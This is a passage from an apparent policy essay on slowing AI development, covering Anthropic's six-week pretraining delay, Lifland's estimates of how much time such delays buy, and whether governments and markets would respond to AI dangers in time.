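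On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said the delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

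Lifland estimates how much time these steps would buy:

- The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.
- The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the acceleration, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.
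- A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in models from January 2027, would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months.

These are medians of very wide ranges. The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the later training run can presumably use the results. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a company can give up much of its lead without slowing the whole field by more than a few days.

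### Dangers that unfold over months

An AI emergency response could take much longer than a bank rescue and still come early enough. A bank that may be unable to open on Monday may need rescuing over the weekend, but if AI research took a year to become dangerous, a government could spend two months checking the evidence. It might also make a better decision with the extra time. Hurried financial rescues can be poorly designed, like Japan's first capital injection, or need changing within weeks, like the US Treasury's plan in 2008.

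This is a strong objection to treating a weekend as the standard, but extra time helps only if officials use it. The thrifts' regulators and the Japanese finance ministry had years, and spent many of them hoping that the losses would shrink. Officials also may not know how much time they have. In the earlier example, a government's response would take nine months with a clear signal alone and ten with ready plans alone. If the danger became uncontrollable after eight months, the government would respond in time only if it had both.

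How early a response has to start depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He believes companies can build it safely at a slower pace. If Lifland is right, even a perfect weekend response to an obvious emergency would come years too late.

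### Would a market fall push governments the wrong way?

A market signal could speed up the wrong response. In 2008, frightened constituents helped persuade Congress to rescue financial companies. If AI shares collapsed, people with pensions invested in them and lenders to data-centre companies might want the government to support the industry, perhaps by guaranteeing its debts or relaxing regulations on it. Such support would help companies pay their lenders, but it could also fund faster research.

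The pressure would be most harmful if limits on AI research had caused the fall. On 5 November investors sold AI shares partly because they feared that the Democrats' election victory would delay data centres. A government that stopped a major training run might see a larger fall within minutes, while the disaster it hoped to prevent would remain invisible. The fall would then be a forcing event, but it would push members of Congress who had voted for the halt to reverse their decision.

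Investors don't always punish restraint, though. On the day Anthropic announced its training delay, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or hoped that a law would slow Anthropic's rivals too. One day's trading is weak evidence for either explanation.

A rescue could also give a government some control. The 2008 law allowed the Treasury to take ownership stakes in banks, and a government that lent money to a struggling AI company could require it to limit its research in return. Letting the company fail might slow research less than expected, because whoever bought its data centres could keep the chips running.

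### Observations that would favour each side

| Question | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Will governments act on research evidence alone? | METR's estimate doubles again, and governments respond only with statements and reviews | A government restricts a training run within weeks, without an incident or a market fall |
| Are legal powers enough? | A regulator that can block dangerous models waits for visible harm | It blocks one on the strength of a confidential report |
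| Do incidents work as alarms? | Companies report serious incidents months late, or governments only improve cyber defences | Companies report within days, and governments limit the research involved |
| Are voluntary steps effective? | Anthropic resumes pretraining in January without meeting its higher standard | It waits longer because it has not met the standard |
| Do governments use extra time well? | They wait for clearer evidence | They pass laws, train inspectors and rehearse a halt |
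| Can market falls substitute for better evidence? | Governments support AI companies and relax their rules | Governments use the fall to impose limits on dangerous research |

Anthropic's decision in January will be one of the first of these tests, although outsiders may struggle to judge whether the company has met its own standard. The questions about evidence and legal powers will be harder to separate, because a new law could give a government inspectors and the power to block models at the same time. If its responses then became faster, it would be hard to tell which had made the difference. Giving several governments the same confidential evidence when only some could legally stop a training run would be more informative. If the governments with that power acted within weeks and the others did not, legal powers would probably matter more than market signals. If they all waited, the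 missing deadline would be a more likely explanation.
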